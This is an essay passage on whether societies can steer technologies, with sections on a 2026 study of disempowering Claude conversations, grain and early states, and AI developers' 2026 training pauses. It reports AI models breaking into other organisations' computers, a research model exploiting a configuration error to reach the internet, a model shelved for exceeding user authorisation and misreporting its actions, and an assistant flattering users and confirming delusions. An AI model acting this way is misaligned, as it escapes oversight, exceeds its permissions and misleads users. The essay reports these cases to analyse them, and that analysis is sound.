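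A society can keep a skill alive among specialists after most people have lost it, as long as it can tell who still has the skill. Someone who learned to program with AI's help and someone who let AI do the work can produce identical programs. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that does not enforce limits on AI, and checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to support their practice and kept out those who used it to replace practice. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so other differences between users could explain part of this. Still, a profession could test its members under supervision and without AI.

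Practising without AI can put patients at risk, though. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors switched AI off one day in five to stay in practice, they would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients out of every 1,000. The true figure may be lower, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in those trials did worse without AI than they would have before it arrived. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, where a mistake would harm nobody.

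### How people's wants adapt to technology

Even people who have the skills to change a technology may stop wanting to. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described one way this happens, which he called reverse adaptation. He argued that in large technological systems, people often adjust their goals to suit the technology they have, instead of using it to pursue goals they already had. After a space agency has landed people on the Moon, it still has rockets, launch sites and thousands of engineers, so its managers look for somewhere else to go. A company with spare capacity may advertise until people want more of what it makes. A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to treat high scores on those tests as the purpose of teaching.

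Adjusting ends to means is not always a mistake. Nobody wanted to telephone a daughter on another continent before telephones existed, and someone who inherits a piano may discover a love of music. If reverse adaptation were defined to include these cases, almost every new pleasure would be suspect. Winner's examples are more troubling when an organisation promotes new wants mainly to keep itself busy, or when people would reject the new aim if they thought about it.

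The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster studied a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. The fox does not choose to stop wanting the grapes or notice why he has stopped. Someone who cannot afford a car and deliberately learns to enjoy walking, by contrast, has changed what she wants on purpose. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If the fox wanted the grapes again once they came within reach, he had only been adapting to not being able to get them. A person who tries two ways of life and comes to prefer one will usually still prefer it when both are available.

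Elster's fox stops wanting something out of his reach, while Winner's organisations find new uses for what they already have. Both kinds of change make it hard to judge a technology by asking people whether they like the result. Suppose a village turns into an industrial town over two generations, and the villagers and their grandchildren would score the two ways of life as follows.

| | Villagers' score | Grandchildren's score |
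|---|---|---|
| Village life | 8 | 3 |
| Town life | 5 | 6 |

The villagers would have voted against the change, and their grandchildren would vote against reversing it. If satisfaction scores can be compared across generations, which many economists doubt, the grandchildren are also less satisfied with the town than the villagers were with the village. Elster raised a similar problem about the Industrial Revolution. Neither a population's refusal to give up a technology nor the objections of people who lived before it therefore shows whether adopting it was an improvement.

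Winner thought that such changes mostly happen without anyone paying attention. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) he called this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People think of a technology as a tool they can pick up and put down, so they ask whether it works and overlook how it rearranges their lives. He compared walking down a street with driving down it. A walker can stop to look in a shop window or talk to a neighbour, but a driver can hardly exchange a word with anyone, which is not something people decided on when they bought cars.

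Stockholm's traffic charge had a similar effect on opinion. Polls before the trial found that most residents opposed the charge, but after it a narrow majority voted to bring the charge back, and support kept growing once it was permanent. Residents may have learned that the charge worked, or they may have resigned themselves to it. The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson has said that many who changed their minds believed they had liked the charge all along.

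### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

AI systems might change people's wants more directly than cars do, because people ask AI for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit them. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, or write a public comment for her that does not express her view.

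Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values. In Sharma and colleagues' example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Following someone else's advice is not automatically disempowering either, since patients reasonably rely on doctors and children on parents.

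A conversation seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies were following him, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent for those about software.

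They also looked for signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

These figures are rough. Over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that Claude called severe might have seemed moderate to a person. Severe distortion of beliefs is so rare that if Claude wrongly gave that label to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the cases it found. But the study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so it probably missed many people who regretted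 something later or never realised what had happened.

The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether Claude changed what people want over months or years. They also did not compare Claude's users with people who took the same problem to a friend, a priest or an astrologer, and some of those people would have received worse advice. The results come from one company's product, whose users may differ from other people.

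In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of people were leaving ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Many people evidently like being agreed with or told what to do, at least at the time.

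### Whether people can steer a technology that has shaped them

Every upbringing shapes what people want, so wants shaped by a technology can still be their own. But some upbringings make it much easier than others to reconsider those wants. A farmer's daughter who has met people with other jobs, knows why her parents wanted her to farm and could afford to leave has had a real chance to change her mind. If she stays, her wish to farm is as much her own as any wish could be. Another daughter, who has never met anyone but farmers, might say just as sincerely that she wants to farm, but nobody could tell whether she would still want to if she had a choice. Whole populations can end up in the second daughter's position when everyone has adopted a technology and no one remembers living without it.

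Dennett's definition of control also helps, because it depends on what would happen if people's wants changed. Stockholm's residents could have voted against the traffic charge, and the city would then have left it switched off. They were therefore in control, even though the trial had altered what many of them wanted. The trial probably helped them use that control well, since they had recently lived both with and without the charge and could compare the two.

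A technology is harder to steer when the company that makes it measures people's wants with the same product that shapes them. Suppose an AI assistant flatters its users, they come to expect flattery and rate it highly, and the company trains the next version on those ratings. Users would get what they asked for every time, but the assistant would drift towards something few of them would have chosen at the start. They could still change it by giving different ratings, but they would have less and less reason to.

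Nobody has shown that this is happening. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. When they used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers hardly rose or fell. A company could learn more by asking users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice, and by comparing them with people who had managed without it. But the company decides whether to ask, and what to do if the results are bad for business.

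## Who within a society decides how the technology is used

People who use an AI assistant can stop using it, but they have no say in what its maker decides. Asking whether humanity controls AI ignores this difference. Critics of the question object that a technology is always used by particular people, often on other people, rather than by humanity as a whole. They would rather ask who uses it to control whom.

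### Lewis on power over nature

The writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures he gave in 1943, that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well." His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. In peacetime anyone with enough money could use them, but the people who made, owned or sold them could withhold them. Lewis thought that paying for a flight gave a passenger no more power of his own than paying someone to carry him. Aeroplanes and the wireless also made people targets of bombs and propaganda, and contraceptives gave the living power over who would be born.

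C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that technology gives some people power over others even when nobody misuses it, so better morals would not solve the problem. He thought public ownership would only change who held that power, giving it to a government over its people or to one nation over others. Each generation also has power over later ones. He most feared a future generation that could shape its descendants' minds through breeding and psychology, because a few hundred people would then rule billions.

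Lewis was right that "man" is too vague a name for whoever holds power, and Butler's "man" who serves the machines has the same problem. But Lewis went too far in saying that *each* new power gives some people power over others. An owner's refusal matters only if people need the thing and cannot get it elsewhere. If one shop refuses to sell someone a spade, they can go to another shop or ask a blacksmith to make one. If every technology gave some people power over others to the same degree, two crops that fed people equally well would be equally useful to a ruler, but the history of grain suggests that they are not.

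### Why grain suits tax collectors

The American political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes the main passage. Wheat and barley grow above ground and the whole crop ripens at about the same time, so officials who arrive at harvest can see all of it and take a share. They can also estimate the yield beforehand from soil quality, or wait for the farmers to thresh the grain and then empty the granary. Grain keeps well, divides into exact measures and is valuable enough to cart.

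Farmers can leave potatoes or cassava in the ground for a year or two after they ripen and dig them up as needed. A tax collector would have to do the same digging for a heavy load that spoils quickly. According to Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories*, Scott noted in an earlier book that people avoiding the state in Southeast Asia favoured root crops for this reason.

According to a theory that goes back at least to Adam Smith, farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus supported rulers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) reply in *The Origin of the State* that a growing population would have eaten any surplus, and that taxation can create a surplus where none existed.

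Suppose 400 farmers in the imagined valley grow exactly enough for 400 people. If there were only 225 farmers, each would have more land, and together they would grow enough for 300. A ruler starts taking a quarter of every harvest. Families can no longer feed as many children, so the population falls. Once it reaches 225, the ruler's quarter feeds 75 officials and soldiers, the rest feeds the farmers, and their numbers hold steady. If they grew only cassava, which rots soon after harvest, the ruler would find it very hard to feed an army this way.

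Those 225 farmers could not go back to foraging in a valley that supports only 100 foragers, but they might be able to leave it. Much of the land around the first states was thinly settled, and many of their subjects did leave. Scott points out that Mesopotamian legal codes are full of penalties for running away, and that kings fought wars more often for captives than for territory. He cites the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that rulers need to keep workers in bondage only while there is free land to escape to, and that once land is scarce, controlling it is enough. *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François that fits this argument. They found that states tended to form where poorer land surrounded fertile land, as in the Nile valley, so that farmers who left would have been much worse off.

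The farmers may have gained something from their rulers, because stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors. In a model that Mayshar and colleagues built, farmers do better under a selfish ruler who keeps bandits away than under no ruler. But they grow root crops, which nobody can tax or loot, unless cereals yield enough extra to make up for what is taxed or stolen. The University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022) quotes Mayshar calling productive root crops "a curse of plenty", because they prevented states from forming and held back economic development. Scott would probably have disagreed, since he thought that most people lived better outside the early states.

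### How strong the evidence on cereals is

Mayshar and colleagues tested their theory on the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies, mostly as observers described them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The atlas ranks political organisation on five levels, from communities with no higher authority to large states. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average than the others.

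However, rulers might have made their subjects grow cereals, in which case the states would explain the crop. To address this, the researchers used climate, which no ruler could change. For each society, they estimated how many more calories a hectare could yield from cereals than from root crops if farmed with only rain and simple methods. Where this advantage was one standard deviation larger (a typical distance from the average), a society was about 21 percentage points more likely to live on cereals, and its political organisation was about a quarter of a level higher. If climate affects politics only through the choice of crop, the additional 21 cereal-growing societies in every hundred must account for the whole of this average increase. Growing cereals would then raise a society by about 1.2 levels, enough to turn a tribe into a small chiefdom. The land's overall productivity made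 no clear difference.

But climate can affect politics in other ways, such as through disease. So Mayshar and colleagues also studied what happened after 1492, when ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava out of the Americas and wheat and rice into them. Between 1000 and 1950, governments developed further in countries where this exchange had increased the advantage of cereals. The timing does not fit well, because most of the change came in the sixteenth century, and the researchers say that farmers in Europe and Africa did not adopt American crops until the seventeenth. In the Americas, the Spanish brought wheat and colonial government together. Leaving out colonies reduced the estimated effect by about a third.

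The result for the Ethnographic Atlas is also fragile. In a replication, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original numbers almost exactly, then tried other reasonable methods. When they capped the most extreme 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage, one of the main estimates fell by half and could have been due to chance. They also could not rule out chance for this estimate when they controlled for broad climate zones as well as land productivity. In a simple comparison, cereals accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in political organisation. The replication did not cover the evidence from other periods.

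In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate the order in which farming, taxes and states appeared. Grain most likely came before states and made later taxation more likely, whereas intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them. They warn that a causal interpretation depends on their model's assumptions and that some of their data are sparse.

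Many people grew grain for a long time without a state. Slate Star Codex gives 6000 BC for early permanent settlements in Mesopotamia and 3300 BC for Uruk, the first real city-state. In the 1930s, the anthropologist Meyer Fortes described the Tallensi of northern Ghana, who lived mainly on millet and had no central government. The Incas, however, filled state storehouses with potatoes as well as maize, because people in the Andes had learned to freeze-dry potatoes to keep for years. This exception supports Scott's reasoning better than his rule about cereals, since the deciding factor was whether the food could be stored.

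Grain therefore seems to have made people easier to rule without making rulers inevitable. Wheat and potatoes both increase people's power over nature, but wheat probably gave rulers more power over farmers than potatoes did. The difference depended on whether officials could see, seize and store the crop, and whether the farmers had anywhere else to go.

### What Marx and the Luddites objected to

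A ruler took part of the harvest but usually left farmers to work the fields in their own way, whereas a mill owner decided how people worked his machines. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx distinguished between machinery and its use by owners for profit. A power loom makes the same cloth in less time, so it could shorten the working day, but Marx argued that mill owners had reason to lengthen it instead. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years does as much work as one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen. But the owner who runs it longer each day recovers his money twice as fast and is less likely to be left with an outdated machine.

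If the owners set the long hours and the looms didn't require them, a law could shorten the hours without changing the looms. Parliament did this in 1847, when it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Employers at first evaded the law by working people in relays, so Parliament had to amend it.

Skidelsky (2023) argues in *The Machine Age* that the economist John Maynard Keynes overlooked this question of power. In 1930 Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would need to work only three hours a day. Average incomes in rich countries have since risen about fivefold, much as he expected, but the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. Skidelsky says Keynes assumed that everyone would share the gains. He also gives two reasons for the long hours that have less to do with power: people keep wanting more things, and many find meaning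 in their work.

Marx was unfair to many of the Luddites when he gave them as an example of workers who had not yet learned to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves. The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who began breaking stocking frames in 1811. They earned their living on these frames, which had been invented more than 200 years earlier. They objected to employers who cut their pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings out of cut and sewn cloth. They often broke those employers' frames and left other employers' frames alone.

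The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to the shearing frame because it could eliminate their trade. But some people in the trade had proposed introducing it gradually, or taxing machine-finished cloth to support the men who lost their work. In 1809 Parliament instead repealed the old laws that protected the croppers, and in 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. The croppers had wanted a say in how fast the machine arrived and who paid for the change, but very few of them could vote.

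### Whether a design can favour one group

Marx's distinction is blurred because owners also influence which machines engineers design. He remarked that one could write a history of inventions made solely to defeat strikes. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Langdon Winner argued that a design can settle a dispute between groups of people, sometimes for decades.

Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" gives the example of the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago, which installed machines for casting metal in the 1880s. Efficiency doesn't explain the purchase, because the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers they replaced. But those workers had organised a union, and the machines let the company do without them. The company stopped using the machines after three years, and by then the union had collapsed.

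A design can also favour one group without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which was too expensive for small farms. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He attributed this to years of university research that suited large farms, not to a plot against small farmers.

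Winner's best-known example, which is also his weakest, comes from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks. Moses supposedly had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses to pass under, which kept poor and black people away from his park at Jones Beach. In 1999 the German sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that buses were not allowed on the parkways anyway, that low bridges were common on such roads, and that buses could reach the beach by other routes.

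Joerges did not defend Moses's views on race, and the story about Moses's motives may still be true. The historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges in 2017 and found that on one of Moses's Long Island parkways they were on average more than a foot lower than on comparable roads near New York. But the ban on buses would have kept them off the parkways however high the bridges were. The height matters mainly if somebody later wants to lift the ban, because legislators can change a rule quickly but rebuilding about 200 bridges would take years and a great deal of money.

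Winner also made the stronger claim that a few technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. His example was the atomic bomb, which is too dangerous to keep without a strict chain of command. AI does not clearly belong in this group. Only a few organisations have the money and computing power to train the most capable systems, but many more can run a trained system.

### Who controls the leading AI systems

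*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economics paper, opens with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt asks the American government for a lease on Ohio and threatens to share its knowledge with China if refused. Later it gives the government a plan to clear the national debt and warns that the plan must be followed exactly. The government doesn't follow it exactly, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue.

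Carvalho thinks it is more useful to see the yogurt as the new elite that AI will create than as AI itself, which is how most viewers would see it, and asks who will control the people who control AI. A single AI system can do many kinds of mental work anywhere in the world, so a few companies could end up supplying something that nearly every business needs. Governments that want growth and fear their rivals might exempt those companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then punish a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off its access. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast, and it depends on how hard it is for other companies to catch up.

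The government in the story gets into trouble because it relies on advice it cannot check, from a source that has no competitor. It would be in the same trouble if the advice came from a company. The two interpretations are also compatible, since owners who could not steer their system would have power over other people only as long as the system happened to do what they wanted.

A few people formally control the leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the board, although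 a large enough shareholder majority can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Legal control of a company is not always enough to decide how it is run. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The board depended on the company's staff, much as an early king depended on farmers who might run away. Staff would lose this power over their employers if AI systems could do their work.

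Customers are harder to cut off when they have alternatives. Several developers publish models that anyone with suitable computers can download and run, and no company can take back a downloaded copy. Computing power is more concentrated than the models are. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States. A country that relies on downloaded models may therefore still need to run them on someone else's computers.

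A government can also gain power from AI without owning a leading developer. Skidelsky compares digital surveillance to the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s so that a governor could watch every prisoner without being seen. In the past, officials could not read everyone's messages or follow everyone's payments because that would have taken too many clerks. AI could do much of that work and make people's lives easy for officials to assess.

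### How free the owners are

Who gains from a technology and who could change it often depend on who owns and governs it. But owners may have less freedom than their legal powers suggest. Marx argued that competition forces each capitalist, whatever his character, to do things he might not choose.

In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They said competition from other firms prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. The AI companies that have asked for binding rules on their whole industry say they are in a similar position. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to halt AI development at Meta, but he has no such power over competitors such as Google.

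Competition still leaves owners some choices. A company that cannot stop without losing to its competitors may be able to choose which governments it sells to, whether it reports its accidents, and whether its assistant flatters people. Some owners also say they are trapped when they are only reluctant to earn less. The best test is whether they support a rule that would bind them and their competitors equally, as the potters did.

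Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864. Wedgwood and the other owners could not shorten the children's working hours alone, but they could petition Parliament and expect it to listen. Only about one man in five could vote, so most of the children's fathers and all of their mothers had no say in the decision.

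## How societies have limited or given up technologies

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies tend to act late to control technology. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Parliament was similarly late to act on child labour in the Staffordshire potteries, limiting children's hours only after the industry had come to rely on their work.

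More research at the start would not remove the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, points out that many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale, and that an early version may differ greatly from the one that spreads.

Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s because it let engines run smoothly at higher pressure. Carmakers then designed engines that needed this fuel, and refiners planned their plants around it, so removing the lead later meant changing both engines and refineries. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Ignorance of the harm does not fully explain the delay. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned about exhaust fumes the next year. American officials knew enough to be cautious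 when they let sales resume in 1926 after a short suspension.

### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and put it right at little cost. Building in small units, keeping several alternatives in use and watching for trouble all help. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with incrementalism, the view that governments do best by proceeding in small steps.

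Suppose a country can build one large power station for £4 billion, or five small ones, one after another, for £1 billion each. If the design is sound, the small stations cost £1 billion more in total. If the first small station reveals a serious flaw, the country can stop, having lost £1 billion instead of £4 billion. Building small is cheaper on average if the chance of a flaw exceeds 25 per cent.

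Keeping a decision reversible therefore protects against mistakes, but a company racing its rivals may decide that it cannot make the sacrifices this requires. Even when people can reverse a decision quickly, they may have to live with its effects for decades, a limit that Collingridge's definition makes easy to miss.

### How the Amish choose technologies

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, come close to following Collingridge's advice, though for religious reasons. They judge a device mainly by what it would do to their community, such as whether neighbours would visit less or families would spend less time together. Each church district, usually made up of 20 to 40 families, has its own largely unwritten rules, called the Ordnung.

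When a member starts using something new, the ministers may tolerate it for a while and watch what happens. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women of the district say whether they accept the rules, including any changes the ministers propose. If they disagree seriously, the district may postpone communion. Only men can become ministers, though, and the bishop's opinion carries great weight.

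In the early twentieth century, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Church leaders objected that people gossiped on the shared lines and telephoned neighbours instead of visiting them. The leaders banned telephones from houses in about 1910, and the dispute contributed to a split in the church. Families later asked for a way to call a doctor in an emergency, and many districts eventually allowed a telephone in a shed outside, which several households might share. A farmer can ring the vet from the shed, but calls don't interrupt him at dinner. Many Amish people similarly ride in cars that other people own and drive.

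Amish rules on technology mostly cause inconvenience and lost business. Compliance is easy to check in a small district, because everyone can see a telephone wire or a car. Mobile phones have made checking harder, since they need no wire and fit in a pocket. Ministers first visit a member who breaks the rules and ask for a confession. A member who refuses may face expulsion and shunning, in which even relatives limit their contact. Anyone who has joined therefore stands to lose a great deal by leaving. Most Amish children also leave school at about 14, so some of them have had little contact with people who live differently.

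The Amish can refuse many modern technologies partly because other people still use them. They use public roads and modern hospitals, sell to customers who drive to their shops, and refuse military service in a country that has a large army. They still depend on modern technology, but they have kept a good deal of control over how it enters their homes. Even with these limits, their population doubles about every 20 years, because they have large families and most of their children join the church.

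### The Montreal Protocol

From the 1930s, manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, replacing refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. They later used CFCs in spray cans and foam too. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

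In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned CFCs almost completely, from 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

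In 1987, most uses of CFCs had no good substitute ready. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when they looked expensive and regulation looked unlikely. Once governments had set limits, the company had a reason to resume the search, and new refrigerants were on sale within a few years. The treaty therefore helped to create the substitutes that made it work. Many of these, called HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

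Richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that have not joined, which made it less attractive for a country to stay out and supply the others.

Governments report their own production of banned gases and could lie, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

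Manufacturers replaced CFCs within a few years, but one of the main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's parliament ended the country's use of nuclear power after reversing its policy twice. A 2002 law limited how long reactors could run. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010, then abandoned the extension a few months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors closed for good that year. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

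Between 2010 and 2022, nuclear output fell from about 141 to 35 terawatt-hours a year, while renewable output rose from about 105 to 254. Supporters of the nuclear exit say that wind and solar power more than replaced the lost output. Critics reply that if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) made the critics' case against Germany's nuclear phase-out in detail. They estimated what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal shortened lives. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures cover the years soon after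 2011, so they are a weaker guide to the cost of the final closures in 2023.

Supporters of Germany's nuclear exit think this leaves out too much. A serious accident in a crowded country could cost far more, as Japan's bill of more than 20 trillion yen for Fukushima suggests, and nuclear waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In 2017 the four companies that ran the reactors paid €24 billion into a public fund for storing it. But most of the waste already existed, so closing the reactors early avoided only what they would still have produced. The state also paid the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The accident risk is the better argument, but it justifies the exit only if that risk outweighed the deaths from coal smoke.

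Compliance was easy to check because nobody can run a large reactor in secret. But Germany's exit from nuclear power does poorly by Collingridge's standard, because giving up a technology can be as hard to reverse as adopting one. The owners of the last reactors have begun to dismantle them, and new ones would take many years to build. Germany could instead have paid to keep the reactors idle but intact for some years while it learned how well it managed without them.

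### AI companies' pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies' responses are evidence of whether developers can stop.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. According to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, the company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and the company gave no date for resuming it. Some of the added burden was permanent. A new system to warn staff of suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes would need 20 per cent more computing power, The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows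 advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, and repaired the several they found before it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they found.

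Late in September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks for an improved version of a product they already had.

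Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. The Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) adds that some training environments stayed closed until staff had checked them or improved a program that blocks escape attempts.

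In November Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and did not follow a security incident. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. UA.News notes that smaller experiments continued. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had kept releasing updates in recent months.

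These decisions show that developers can stop important work for weeks while their rivals continue, but they are weaker evidence that one would stop for as long as safety required. The leading American companies are so closely matched that one that paused for a year would probably fall well behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

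Outsiders also have little means of checking whether an AI company has delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The commentary accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in a document filed in October, where false statements carry legal risk. But investors could not confirm the dates. A training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, whereas a chemical leak can be detected with satellites and air samples.

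### Pausing development and withdrawing a product

None of these pauses took away a model that customers were using. A port that relies on AI to schedule its ships can carry on as before while the developer delays the next version. If the developer withdrew the current version, the port would need another system or enough trained staff the same day. The pauses therefore tested whether companies could control a technology before people relied on it, which is when Collingridge expected change to be easy.

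OpenAI's earlier experience suggests that withdrawing a product is easy only when users like what replaces it. In April 2025 the company removed an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people, and within days users were back on the previous version. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many people complained that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, even though GPT-5 did better on most tests.

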